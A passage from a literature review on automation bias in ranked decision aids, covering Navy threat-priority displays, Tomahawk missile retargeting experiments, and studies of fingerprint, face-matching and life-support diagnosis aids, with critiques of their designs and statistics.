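The test also wasn't clearly independent of the design. The cues' order of importance came from the same 2000 report as the test data, and the algorithm was built to imitate people with the same kind of experience, so some agreement was to be expected.

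More importantly, an algorithm can agree with experts and still be wrong about real threats. The higher average rating for enemy tracks is some evidence of accuracy, but it doesn't show that individual tracks were rated correctly. Crews need the most help with ambiguous aircraft, and if the experts misjudge one of those, an algorithm that copies them well will misjudge it too.

Liebhaber and Feher wanted a threat display to produce a list that closely matches the lists people make, and to help users avoid errors such as anchoring and confirmation bias (favoring evidence for what one already believes). These aims conflict because a list that matches officers' judgments may repeat their reliance on a few cues. An officer who checks the top track using the same cues will probably agree with the list even when it is wrong.

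Copying experts is still useful because a computer can apply an experienced officer's habits to 100 tracks in the time the officer needs for one, and it won't confuse track 7003 with track 7033. Officers may also find it easier to follow a ranking that resembles their own. But the study gives no reason to think the list would catch a threat that a careful officer would miss.

### The proposed threat window and priority list

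Liebhaber and Feher proposed two linked displays. The first is a threat window that opens when an operator selects a track, preferably close to the track on the map. Its small form shows the track's number, type and bearing, a graph of its past threat ratings, and any earlier track numbers. Officers had asked for both the past ratings and the earlier numbers. The graph would show whether a High rating was new or had lasted for several minutes, and the earlier numbers would help when the system had given one aircraft several different numbers.

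The window shows the current rating as High, Medium or Low, although the algorithm calculates it on the seven-point scale. Air-defense officers had told the researchers that three levels were enough and that a number implies more precision than a subjective judgment can have. The history graph still has seven lines, so some of the finer scale remains visible. A later section covers experiments on words, numbers and graphics.

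The expanded window shows the evidence. Cues appear in order of importance with their current values, and a bar beside each one shows how far it raises or lowers the rating. Here is a simplified version for track 7105 from the earlier invented example, on the assumption that friendly fighters are due back:

| Raises the rating | Cue and value | Lowers the rating |
|---|---|---|
| ■■■ | Identification reply: none | |
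| | Intelligence report: friendly fighters due on this bearing | ■■ |
| ■■ | Altitude: 3,000 feet | |
| ■■ | Speed: 420 knots | |

The guidelines require the window to list the same cues that the algorithm uses, so that officers see the real basis of the rating. Liebhaber and Feher expected the full list to discourage reliance on a few cues. They recognized that putting the favored cues first would not do this, so they added the bars to let an officer see when a favored cue had little effect. But their design also dims the text of every cue outside the top six, which seems likely to encourage officers to rely on a few cues.

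The second display is the priority list, which has its own window. It orders tracks from most to least threatening and gives each track's number, bearing, type and threat rating. It leaves out the recommended actions and countdowns that the early TADMUS list included.

The list doesn't include the evidence. An officer who read only the list would see 7105 at the top, marked High, and would have to select the track and expand its window to find the report about friendly fighters. This takes little effort, but many of Rummel's officers disliked having to click buttons, and a busy officer might well skip it. Like a plain numbered order, the three labels also don't show how close the ratings are.

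Liebhaber and Feher proposed these displays but did not test them. Officers commented on versions of the design, and Liebhaber and Feher wrote that it still needed a usability study. They did not measure whether officers make better decisions with the list, or whether officers check the top track before acting on it.

### Later tests of related aids

A later Navy experiment, described in *Heuristic Automation for Decluttering Tactical Displays* (St. John, Manes and colleagues, 2004), used computed threat ratings differently. In a simulated air-defense task, 27 experienced Navy users watched a crowded airspace and responded to serious threats. An algorithm continually rated the aircraft and dimmed the symbols of the less threatening ones. This aid also directs attention by threat, but it doesn't put any one of the bright symbols first, so the experiment can't show whether people check the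 top item of a ranked list.

Özyurt, Döring and Flemisch (2014) evaluated COGAS, an assistant that helps crews on German Navy ships identify aircraft, which is the step before ranking them. Better identification should improve any threat list that depends on it, but evaluating an identification aid does not test what a crew does once a computer has ranked an aircraft first.

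## What happened when a Tomahawk retargeting aid ranked the missiles?

An experiment on the Tomahawk, the Navy's long-range cruise missile, tested what people do when the top-ranked option is wrong, which the Navy's studies of threat lists didn't test. Participants chose which missile to redirect to a new target, sometimes with a computed grade beside each candidate. For half of the participants, the missile with the best grade was the wrong choice. However, the participants were students working on paper, and the grades applied to weapons, not threats.

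### Redirecting a missile in flight

Controllers can redirect the Tactical Tomahawk to a different target in flight, which was not possible with earlier versions. Shephard Media's *Raytheon demonstrates Tomahawk re-targeting* describes a live test in which a missile from the destroyer USS Gridley transmitted a picture from its camera, then circled until controllers in Bahrain gave it a new aim point on a range off southern California. The missile then dived onto the target.

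The hard part of retargeting is choosing the missile. *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, an undated manuscript by Cummings and Guerlain, gives the example of an enemy antiaircraft launcher whose position is unknown until it starts transmitting. The controller needs a missile with the right warhead and enough fuel to reach the launcher, and has to choose it while it can still be diverted. Diverting a missile leaves its original target with one fewer, so the priorities of both targets matter. The Navy expected that a single strike could involve 128 missiles, and wanted some to circle, or loiter, until a target appeared.

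An earlier prototype had already ranked the options for a related problem. LoPresto, Pollack and colleagues, in *Operator Support Concepts for Tomahawk Strike Management*, described it in 1995. If a missile failed, the computer listed the ways to cover its target and ranked them by three rules:

- A plan that launches no backup missiles is better than one that does.
- A plan with few diversions is better than one with many.
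- Taking a missile from a low-priority target is better than taking one from a high-priority target.

The prototype at first acted only with the operator's approval. The team also planned a mode in which it would carry out the top-ranked action unless the operator overruled it, so an action could go ahead unchecked. The team worried that operators would confuse recommended actions with what the missiles were doing, so it showed the recommendations in separate panels instead of on the map. Prospective operators saw demonstrations and suggested improvements, but LoPresto and colleagues report no test of how well they chose among the ranked options.

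### Which part of the choice to automate

In *The tactical Tomahawk conundrum* (2003), Cummings and Guerlain address the problem of having no experienced controllers to study, because the job didn't exist yet. They drew a decision ladder for the retargeting task. This type of diagram shows the steps from noticing a problem to acting on it, and what the decision maker knows after each step. If a computer takes over some of the steps, the person may miss what they would have learned by doing them.

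Based on the ladder, the task could be divided in two. Finding the missiles that could reach the target means applying fixed rules about fuel and warheads to perhaps 128 missiles, which a computer does better than a person. Choosing the best of them is less clear-cut. Cummings and Guerlain pointed out that a controller might have information the algorithm lacked, for example that an intelligence agency expected a second launcher to appear soon or that one missile's communications were getting worse. They decided to test recommendations on paper before building the software.

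### The matrix and its circles

Each participant worked from a printed decision matrix with missiles down the side and targets across the top. This simplified version is invented:

| Missile | New target | Bridge | Factory | Runway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | ○ (10:00) | D | | (8:15) |
| M2 | | | D | |
| M3 | ● (6:00) | (7:05) | | D |
| M4 | ◐ (9:00) | (2:20) | D | |

The letter D marks the target a missile is already flying toward. A time in parentheses means the controller could divert the missile to that target, and gives the minutes and seconds left to decide. An empty cell means the missile can't go to that target. Rows at the bottom of the real matrix showed how many missiles each target required and how many it had, so participants could see whether diverting a missile would leave its original target with too few.

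The circles were the decision aid. A black circle meant the best fit between missile and target, and a white one meant a poor fit. An algorithm rated the fit using the time to impact, the priorities of the missile and the target, whether the missile could loiter, and how much loitering time it had left.

In the invented matrix, M3 has the black circle. Suppose intelligence analysts expect a second launcher to appear soon in a place only M3 can reach. The controller should keep M3 free and send M4, even though M4's circle is only half black.

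The aid counts as a ranked list because one candidate is visibly first. But the missiles stayed in their own rows, so the one ranked first wasn't necessarily at the top. If people favor whatever they read first, this layout would have weakened the effect.

Even without the circles, the matrix ruled out missiles that couldn't reach the target, so the experiment compared a filtered list with one that was also ranked. That makes it more useful here than a comparison with raw data, which would have mixed the benefits of filtering with those of ranking.

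### What the students did

Seventy undergraduates from a University of Virginia class on human-machine interfaces began the experiment. They trained for about an hour and a half, including a slide presentation and six practice sessions, and then took a quiz on reading the matrix. Six did too poorly to continue, which left 64.

Each student completed two trials about five minutes apart, one with the circles and one without. The students heard a briefing on the scenario, saw a map of the missiles and targets on a classroom screen, and circled their answer on the paper matrix. Other students timed them with stopwatches. For half of the participants, the trial with the aid included intelligence that the algorithm couldn't use and that made its recommendation wrong. Cummings and Guerlain varied the order of the trials to balance the effects of practice.

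Students decided significantly faster with the circles (F(1,62) = 37.1, p < .001). The aid accounted for about 37 percent of the variation in decision time that the other factors in the analysis didn't explain (partial eta squared = .374). That is a large effect, but the manuscript doesn't give the average times, so we can't tell how many seconds the aid saved.

The aid made no significant difference to accuracy overall (p = .222). But among students using the aid, those given a wrong recommendation gave significantly fewer correct answers than those given a right one (p = .024). Whether the recommendation was right had no significant effect on how long they took.

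Cummings and Guerlain concluded that the aid seemed to induce automation bias and that designers should change it or leave it out. They acknowledged that their accuracy tests did not establish cause and effect.

### Right half the time

The overall accuracy result is easy to misread as showing that ranking doesn't help people choose. The recommendation was wrong for half of the students, so a benefit from good advice could have canceled out the harm from bad advice. Suppose that people choose correctly 70 percent of the time without the aid, 85 percent of the time when its advice is right, and 55 percent of the time when its advice is wrong. These figures are invented. If the advice is right with probability r, accuracy with the aid is

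0.85r + 0.55(1 − r) = 0.55 + 0.30r

At r = 0.5, this comes to 70 percent, the same as without the aid, and at r = 0.9 it comes to 82 percent. An aid that looks useless in an experiment like this one could therefore be valuable in service if it is usually right and its rare errors don't do much more harm than ordinary ones. The experiment can't show how often a real retargeting algorithm would be right.

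### Did the ranking cause the errors?

Students with a wrong recommendation also had a harder problem than those with a right one, because they had to notice the intelligence, understand what it meant for each missile, and reconcile it with the matrix. Some of them might have chosen badly even without any circles.

Giving the same conflicting intelligence to people without the aid would help show whether the misleading circles lowered accuracy. If 60 percent chose correctly without the aid and only 40 percent did so with the circles, the circles would be a likely cause of the difference. If both groups scored 40 percent, the problem would have been hard even without the circles. Cummings and Guerlain don't report how accurate unaided students were when intelligence conflicted with the algorithm, but they cite an aircraft icing experiment that included this comparison. In that experiment,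 pilots without an aid did better than pilots whose aid gave wrong advice.

The statistics raise another problem. Cummings and Guerlain tested accuracy with the McNemar test, which is meant for paired answers. It suits the comparison between working with and without the aid, because each student did both. The test would show whether the number of students who were right only with the aid differs from the number who were right only without it by more than chance would explain.

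The test doesn't suit the comparison between right and wrong recommendations, because different students received each kind and there are no natural pairs. Cummings and Guerlain say they chose it because the independent and dependent variables each had two possible values, but that isn't enough to justify it. If they paired each student's recommendation (right or wrong) with that student's answer (right or wrong), they instead tested whether more students were right despite bad advice than were wrong despite good advice.

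That test can give a significant result even when the advice has no effect. Suppose 32 students get good advice, 32 get bad advice, and 24 in each group choose correctly, so accuracy is 75 percent in both. Then 24 students were right despite bad advice and eight were wrong despite good advice, and an exact McNemar test on those two numbers gives p = .007.

The manuscript doesn't make clear whether this happened, and it shows the counts only as bars on a chart. If, for example, 28 of 32 students were right with good advice and 20 of 32 with bad advice, an ordinary chi-square test for separate groups would give a p-value of about .02. So the reported p-value of .024 could reflect a substantial difference, but it is weaker evidence than it looks.

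### Nobody measured checking

Even if the misleading circles did cause errors, the experiment doesn't show that students stopped checking. It measured only the time taken and whether the answer was right. A student who never looked at the intelligence would get the same result as one who studied it, decided it didn't matter, and sent the black-circled missile. Both would count as automation bias, but a display that makes the intelligence more prominent might help the first student and do nothing for the second.

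With three candidates, a student given a misleading recommendation could choose either the recommended missile or the other wrong one. In the invented example, sending M3 would be a commission error, but sending M1 would not, because the aid graded it worst. Cummings and Guerlain report how many answers were right and wrong, but not how many of the wrong ones followed the aid.

The decision times don't show why students were faster with the circles. They may have skipped the checking, or they may have saved time because the circles had already combined several factors they would otherwise have had to weigh. People who notice that a recommendation conflicts with intelligence might be expected to slow down, but there was no significant slowdown. That hints that some students missed the conflict, but a nonsignificant result is weak evidence that the times were the same.

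Researchers could learn much more from a follow-up that recorded which missile each person chose and which information they looked at first. The software could hide the intelligence report until the participant clicks on it, though the extra click might discourage people from reading it.

### A second account of the experiment

Cummings also described the experiment in a 2004 conference paper, *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems*, but the details differ. The conference paper describes two separate groups of participants, whereas in the manuscript every student worked both with and without the aid. The conference paper also assigns different levels of automation and calls the aid a "ranked list", which might suggest missiles sorted from best to worst instead of circles in a matrix.

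The difference in levels matters least, because the manuscript assigns them inconsistently. It puts recommending the best three missiles at level 4 when discussing the scale, but puts the aid at level 2 in the experiment.

The number of groups matters more. If only half of the 64 students had the aid, and half of those had a wrong recommendation, the evidence about bad advice comes from about 16 people instead of 32. The comparison of decision times would also be less precise, because some people are faster than others, and comparing each student with themselves removes that variation.

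The published F statistic fits both accounts. Its second number, 62, could come from comparing two separate groups totaling 64 people or from the manuscript's design. Other details make the manuscript's account more likely to be correct. The manuscript states that each student had a session with the aid and one without, and it explains how the order varied. Its chart of answers given with the aid also has a scale that runs to 30, which would be odd if there were only about 16 people in each condition. Anyone citing the experiment should say which account they are using.

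### The next prototype filtered but did not rank

For the next, more realistic prototype, Cummings and Guerlain kept the filter and dropped the circles. The computer would find every missile that could reach the new target and show how long the controller had to divert each one, but the controller would choose without a recommendation.

The researchers presented filtering rather than ranking as a cautious first step. The system was new, it had no experienced users, and a mistake could send a million-dollar missile to the wrong place. They planned to reconsider recommendations once they had seen how people chose missiles with the prototype. The decision was reasonable given the experiment's weaknesses, but it isn't evidence that filtering produces better choices than ranking. It also gave up speed, the one clear benefit they had found. As with any filtered list, an error in the data could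 hide a good option, in this case a usable missile whose warhead was recorded wrongly.

Two later experiments used the matrix. In *Measuring the effectiveness of a "decision matrix" for missile retargeting decisions*, Jones and Guerlain (2004) had 42 University of Virginia students control 8, 12 or 16 missiles, with or without the matrix. They concluded that the matrix was useful, although the results did not confirm earlier estimates of how the number of missiles affects performance. This supports showing controllers the matrix but does not indicate whether to add a ranking to it.

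In the other experiment, 42 Navy participants used the new prototype. One screen showed a map and a timeline of the missiles, and the other showed the matrix and a chat window (Cummings, 2004, *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces*). Questions from a superior arrived in the chat window. Despite repeated instructions to put retargeting first, many participants answered the questions first, even when a retargeting decision was urgent.

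Cummings classed participants as "chatty" if they were still answering messages ten seconds after learning that they had to retarget a missile. Chatty participants tended to have lower scores for the speed and accuracy of their decisions (r = −0.292, p = .008). The relationship is modest and accounts for about 9 percent of the variation in scores, and Cummings looked for it only after noticing the behavior. Still, it suggests that a controller can neglect the matrix altogether, whether or not it ranks the missiles. The experiment had no ranked version for comparison, so it can't show whether a black circle would have helped distracted participants or led them to choose too hastily.

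This prototype was a research simulation. The Navy controls the missile with the Tactical Tomahawk Weapons Control System. In *User-Centered Design*, Rigsbee and Fitzpatrick (2012) use that system as a case study of designing around users' needs.

### More calls for help under time pressure

*Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) cites the 2004 conference paper for the view that automation bias is a particular problem when people face many options and little time. The retargeting experiment can't show this by itself because it didn't compare people under more and less time pressure, though a later experiment on planning Tomahawk strikes made that comparison.

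In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues had participants match missiles on several ships to planned missions before launch. Each missile needed the right warhead and navigation equipment for its mission. Participants also had to cover the most important missions first and prefer missiles more likely to hit and ships due back in port soon. They could make the matches by hand or press a button to have the computer produce a complete plan. The computer's plan always met the equipment requirements but usually wasn't the best one available, and the training made this clear.

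The researchers recruited 18 people, mostly MIT students, and analyzed data from 16 after software problems ruined the rest. Participants had five minutes for each of two scenarios. In one, new orders arrived after three and a half minutes and reversed the missions' priorities, leaving a minute and a half to revise the plan.

Participants called on the automation more often in the scenario with the new orders, where the odds of making more calls were twice as high (95 percent confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42, p = .01). Calls did not differ significantly between the two scenarios in the first three and a half minutes, before the orders changed, so the increase probably wasn't due to one scenario starting out harder.

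Time pressure may not have been the only reason for the extra calls, because the new orders also gave participants a new problem to solve. Someone who had used the computer for the first plan might use it again for the second, even with plenty of time. The researchers could have separated the two explanations by reversing the priorities in both scenarios and allowing more time afterward in one of them.

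Boussemart and colleagues also looked for changes in strategy by counting three common sequences of actions, which together made up about 85 percent of what participants did. In one, the participant chose a criterion, asked the computer for a match, and evaluated the result. In the other two, the participant browsed the options and either evaluated and selected one or selected one and made a match by hand. Neither the frequency of any sequence nor overall performance changed significantly under time pressure.

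This is the closest either Tomahawk experiment came to measuring whether participants checked the computer's match, since one of the sequences included evaluating it. But with only 16 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a real change. A count of evaluations also can't show how careful they were. Participants did better in their second scenario, which suggests that they were still learning the task. Several said afterward that they should have used the automation when the orders changed but had felt too pressed to think of it.

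Participants' attitudes toward the automation varied widely. Some refused to use it because they didn't know how the algorithm worked and thought they could do better themselves. An experienced US Air Force officer, who was used to planning flights with a computer, considered the algorithm's plans good enough. The participant who performed best under high time pressure also trusted the algorithm. After the orders changed, this participant had the computer make a new plan, then improved it by changing two missiles' assignments.

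## Do people stop checking once an item is ranked first?

No published study appears to have measured whether air-defense officers check the top track on a ranked threat list before they act on it. In the TADMUS tests, observers noted where officers looked, but nobody deliberately put the wrong track on top. The Tomahawk experiment included misleading advice but recorded only the students' answers and response times. The best evidence comes from studies of fingerprint examiners, people matching faces, and engineering students running a simulated life-support system. Most people in those studies kept checking, but they often missed the error.

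### Three explanations for one wrong choice

Suppose a list wrongly puts a friendly fighter first and 40 of 100 officers order an engagement. Some may never have opened the report that friendly fighters were due back. Some may have read it but given it too little weight. Others may have reasoned that the list is nearly always right and that their time was better used on another track. All 40 engagements would count as commission errors, and accuracy would be 60 percent regardless of how many officers had each reason.

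To tell the explanations apart, researchers have to record what people open, how long they look at it, and how their checking changes with the circumstances.

| Explanation | Data opened | Viewing time | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not look | Contrary data left unopened | Short | Fall if the display puts the contrary data in plain view |
| Looked but gave it too little weight | Contrary data opened | Normal, or longer if the person noticed a conflict | Continue even when the data are in plain view |
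| Reasonably relied on the aid | Few items when the aid is reliable or checking is slow, more when a mistake would be costly | Short when little is at stake | Occur when the aid fails, but cost less overall than checking everything |

On any single decision, an officer who relies on the list for good reasons looks the same as one who is careless. An observer can tell them apart only over many decisions, by seeing whether the officer checks more when the list becomes less reliable or the stakes rise.

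### What people opened before they followed bad advice

Two studies found that some people followed poor advice when better information was available. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) had airline pilots reroute flights around bad weather. When the computer proposed a poor route, pilots who saw it were more likely to choose it than pilots who had to plan their own. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flight task with completely reliable gauges and a monitoring aid that was sometimes wrong. Some students did what the aid advised even when the gauges contradicted it. Skitka and colleagues acknowledged that such errors could come from failing to seek other information or from discounting it.

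In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) logged every reading that participants opened. The participants, engineering students, supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When an alarm sounded, they had to work out which of nine faults had occurred and send the right repair order. Each gauge was hidden until the student clicked on it, and then stayed visible for ten seconds. Confirming a diagnosis took two to four readings, and the hardest faults also required the student to adjust the system and watch what happened.

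In the first experiment, 42 students had an aid that displayed a diagnosis with each alarm, and 14 worked without one. The researchers warned the aided students that the diagnoses would not always be right and told them to check each one. The aid then gave 18 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a wrong one.

Eighteen of the 42 aided students accepted the wrong diagnosis. Only one of the 14 unaided students misdiagnosed the same fault, so it was not especially hard. The published account of the Tomahawk experiment lacks this comparison. The unaided students had by then diagnosed many more faults by hand, which may explain some of the gap. It probably doesn't explain most of it, because the aided students had diagnosed 81 to 86 percent of faults correctly before they got the aid and did about as well after they lost it.

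Failure to open the necessary readings does not explain most of these errors. According to the click records, 11 of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong, while the other seven had skipped at least one. On average, students who made the error opened about as many of the necessary readings as those who avoided it.

Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading when the readings contradicted the aid, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues took this as a sign that the second group had looked at the readings without taking them in. But noticing the conflict may have caused the slower pace, so making people look for longer wouldn't necessarily help them notice it.

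The second experiment tested this idea with 88 other students. As soon as a student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked which readings the student had opened and what they had shown. Eleven students had accepted it:

| What the records and answers showed | Students |
|---|---|
| Left a necessary reading unopened | 6 |
| Opened everything but could not correctly recall what it showed | 4 |
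| Opened everything and knew that it contradicted the aid | 1 |

Three of the four students with faulty recall said the nitrogen flow had been normal, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but it had been much lower. The one student who knew about the contradiction couldn't give a clear reason for siding with the aid. Among the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only four had trouble recalling what they had opened.

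What students remember is imperfect evidence of what they paid attention to. A student who read the gauge correctly and had just accepted the diagnosis might have worked out what the flow "must" have been and reported that instead. But the questions came immediately, and few students seem to have knowingly overridden the evidence. Of the 29 students who followed bad advice across the two experiments, 13 hadn't finished checking and 16 had opened everything.

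If a threat list required officers to open the evidence window before engaging the top track, its log would show that they checked every time. Judging by these students, some officers would still see what they expected to see in the window and engage the track.

### Attention, trust and the first failure

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) attribute most such errors to failures of attention. They argue that people monitor a machine poorly and accept its advice uncritically when they shift attention from the raw data to other work. How much attention people shift depends on the person, the situation and the automation.

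Manzey and colleagues describe how users could come to check less over time. Each correct answer from an aid increases the user's trust, and the user checks a little less. As long as the aid keeps working, checking less does no harm, which encourages the user to keep doing it. A failure has the opposite effect, which is much stronger than the effect of a correct answer.

Their second experiment tested both parts of this by letting some students see the aid fail early. Nine of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail accepted its wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with two of the 44 who had seen it fail at the start (p < .03). The students who had seen the early failure also checked more thoroughly, opening 97 percent of the necessary readings in the longer sessions, against 92 percent for the others. Their stated trust recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses, but their checking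 stayed near its high level even then.

The evidence that a run of successes makes people careless is weaker. Among students who had never seen the aid fail, six of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did so after 20 correct ones. The difference isn't statistically significant, and it is in the opposite direction from what the theory predicts. A laboratory session of a few hours may be too short to show an effect that builds up over months at sea.

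We can't use these error rates to predict how often a tactical action officer on a warship would follow wrong advice, because the rate varies widely even between similar experiments with similar people. Manzey and colleagues cite two earlier studies of much the same task. In one, 21 percent of participants followed the wrong advice, and in the other, 75 percent did.

### When it is reasonable not to check

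Moray and Inagaki (2000) objected in *Attention and Complacency* that missing a rare failure doesn't prove someone was complacent. A person with several things to watch can't watch them all constantly, so even the best possible schedule of checks will miss some failures. To show complacency, a researcher has to compare what people checked with what an ideal operator would have checked.

The life-support experiments offer some support for this view. Over time, the students in the first experiment opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not necessary, while still opening about 94 percent of the necessary ones. They opened nearly 98 percent when checking took two readings and about 91 percent when it also meant adjusting the system. The students cut the least valuable checks first and checked less when checking was slow, much as a sensible operator would.

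Accepting the aid's answer every time would have produced a score of 95 percent (18 of 19 faults), compared with the 91 percent that unaided students averaged over the same period. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) asked people whether two photographs showed the same person and gave them the output of a system that was right every time. No participant matched the system's accuracy, so everyone would have done better by copying it, though they had no way of knowing that in advance.

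Whether a check is worthwhile depends on four quantities. Let p be the probability that the aid is wrong, s the probability that a check reveals the error, L the loss if nobody catches it, and c the cost of checking. A check pays when

p × s × L > c

If the aid is wrong 5 percent of the time and a check catches 60 percent of its errors, checking is worthwhile whenever an uncaught error would do more than about 33 times as much harm as the check. Shooting down a friendly aircraft would usually do far more than 33 times as much harm as a ten-second check. But if a missile was 20 seconds away, the check might not be worthwhile, because the delay could lead to the loss of the ship.

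The formula also shows why looking at information without absorbing it is hard to defend as reasonable reliance. Someone who skips the check at least saves time, while the 16 students who opened every necessary reading and still followed the bad advice spent that time for little or no benefit.

### Moving the right answer down the list

The life-support aid gave a single diagnosis. Fingerprint work is a closer comparison because examiners use a ranked list. A police computer compares a crime-scene print with a large database and returns the most similar prints, best match first. An examiner then decides which, if any, came from the same finger.

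Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, rearranged lists of fingerprints without changing which prints were on them. They slipped 3,680 lists of 15 prints into the normal casework of 23 examiners. Some lists contained the true match, which the researchers had moved to first place, last place, or near one end.

*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) reports that examiners spent more time on whichever print came first. The true match's position in the list also affected how often examiners missed it, either by ruling it out or by calling the comparison inconclusive. False matches came more often from the top of the list, even when the true match was further down. The computer's similarity scores had no such effect, which suggests that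 the examiners were responding to the order itself.

This is the strongest evidence that rank alone can mislead experts, because the examiners were professionals who believed they were working on real cases. They spent more time on the top print and still made more false matches there, which doesn't fit the simple explanation that people stop looking. Perhaps they searched harder for similarities in a print they expected to match, or perhaps they accepted weaker evidence.

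An examiner can reasonably accept weaker evidence for the first print on the list, because most true matches that the computer finds are ranked first. Suppose the first print is the true match half the time and the tenth only one time in 100, and that a certain degree of resemblance is 20 times as likely in a true match as in a false one. An examiner who sees that resemblance should be 95 percent sure of the first print but only 17 percent sure of the tenth. Dror and Wertheim moved the prints around so that rank no longer predicted which one was the true match, and a habit that might work well in ordinary cases produced errors.

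Forensic services still have a good reason to discourage examiners from relying on the ranking, since a court may treat the examiner's opinion as separate from the computer's. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* describes a police fingerprint service that is considering hiding the scores and shuffling the list but wants more research first. An air-defense officer has no duty to ignore the computer's ranking, and shuffling a threat list would lose the time that ranking saves.

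### Lists of faces

Face-recognition software produces similar lists, but the results are less clear. Stewart and Kukucka showed 149 online participants a picture of a robber and three possible matches, with randomly assigned confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. All three people were presumably innocent. Participants rated the face with the top score as most like the robber, at 4.2 on a seven-point scale, against 3.6 for the middle score and 3.2 for the lowest. But they chose the three faces about equally often. Of the 110 people who picked someone, 34.5 percent chose the face marked 98, 31.8 percent the face marked 90, and 33.6 percent the face marked 84.

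The ranking changed how similar the faces looked but not the final choice. The highest score always came first, so the effect of the score can't be separated from the effect of its position. Only 21 of the 149 participants made fewer than two mistakes on an attention check, so many may have paid little attention to the scores. A more careful group might have relied on them either more or less.

In *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026) gave 180 untrained people ten lists of 50 faces, ranked by similarity to a target face the participants had just seen. They measured checking by counting how often people clicked on a face to view it next to the target. Across all ten lists, people who saw several faces at once made about 19 of these comparisons, or roughly two per list, while those who saw one face at a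 time made about 33.

More comparisons went with slightly worse results, with a correlation of −0.18 with correct answers and 0.22 with picking the wrong face. Comparing faces probably didn't cause the errors, since people who are unsure are likely to compare more and also to get more wrong. But the finding is a reason not to use the number of checks as a measure of how well people check.

Some participants saw the computer's similarity percentages but were told to ignore them. When faces appeared one at a time, this group made about 47 comparisons, versus 27 for people who saw no percentages, and was no more accurate. When several faces appeared at once, people told to ignore the percentages made fewer comparisons than people who saw them without the instruction, at least on lists that didn't include the target. Telling people to ignore the computer can evidently change how much they check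 without making them more accurate. Naser and colleagues did not analyze whether errors depended on the target's place in the list, so their experiment can't confirm the fingerprint result.

Experience doesn't necessarily protect people from such mistakes. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, untrained people made errors on more than half of the lists they checked, and passport officers who checked about 60 such lists a day did no better. Nobody had tampered with the ranking, so these errors may have had little to do with rank. Matching unfamiliar faces is hard, and people who can't tell which candidate is right can't correct the computer, however carefully they look.

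### From fingerprints to aircraft

The fingerprint result gives some reason to expect officers to spend more time on tracks near the top of a threat list and to miss dangerous tracks near the bottom more often. It is much weaker evidence of how often this would happen.

Several tracks on a threat list may be dangerous at once, while a fingerprint list has at most one correct match. An officer who finishes with the top track therefore has a reason to move on to the second, and one of the officers Rummel interviewed planned to do so. Officers also keep getting new evidence from a track's altitude and course, whereas fingerprint examiners work from prints that don't change. A mistaken rating may become obvious within a minute, provided the officer has that long and is still watching the track.

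Time pressure probably makes this problem worse. A fingerprint examiner can return to the fifteenth print later, but an air defense officer who spends most of the available time on the top three tracks may never reach the fifteenth, even if they intend to check it.

### The order of evidence is a different problem

Two experiments with serving officers seem to bear directly on this question. Both tested whether the order in which officers received information about an unidentified contact changed their judgment of it. *Research with Patriot Air Defense Officers* (Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues, 1996) studied officers who operate the US Army's Patriot missile system. *Information Order and Outcome Framing* (Perrin, Barnett and colleagues, 2001) studied experienced Navy officers and found that the order did change their judgment.

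In principle, the order in which an officer sees the same evidence shouldn't matter. Suppose an officer starts out 50 percent sure that a track is hostile. One report multiplies the odds that it is hostile by four, and another divides them by four. The two cancel out in either order. But suppose each report instead moves the officer 40 percent of the way toward certainty in the direction it points. If the alarming report comes first, belief that the track is hostile rises to 70 percent and then falls to 42. If the reassuring report comes first, belief falls to 30 percent and then rises to 58. In both cases the officer ends up leaning toward the report that came last.

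That effect is on how officers judge a single track, whereas a ranked list affects which of many tracks they examine and when. Officers in these experiments also received the evidence from the researchers, so they didn't have to decide whether to look for it, as they would with a ranked list.

The two effects could still interact, but only if the officer opens the track's data after seeing the computer's rating, such as "High", on the list. The raw evidence should then pull the officer away from a mistaken rating if later information carries more weight, but the rating should affect how the officer interprets the evidence if first impressions carry more weight.

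## Are ranked lists better or worse than unranked ones?

People tend to decide faster with a ranked list than with an unranked one. They also tend to decide more accurately when the top item is right, but often do worse when it is wrong. The better list overall depends mainly on how often the ranking is right, although time pressure and how serious the different mistakes are can change which is better.

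The Tomahawk experiment compared a filtered display with and without grades, but the students who saw a wrong grade also had a harder problem to solve. An experiment on ground combat made a fairer comparison.

### One targeting task, four displays

In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007), Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman had 18 participants identify the most dangerous enemy unit on a simulated battlefield and choose a friendly unit to engage it. A map showed the enemy units, the friendly battalions and artillery, and a headquarters. A separate window showed the computer's help, which came in four forms. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (2007), by Parasuraman and the US Army researchers Barnes and Cosenzo, describes these forms.

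| Display | What participants saw | The researchers' label |
|---|---|---|
| Unranked list | Possible pairings of enemy and friendly units, with data such as the distance between them | Information automation |
| Full ranked list | Every possible pairing, in order of priority | Low decision automation |
| Short ranked list | The top three pairings | Medium decision automation |
| Single recommendation | The best pairing | High decision automation |

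Each item paired a threat with a weapon, so the ranking combined threat evaluation with weapon assignment. The computer's advice was right 80 percent of the time at the higher reliability level and 60 percent at the lower one.

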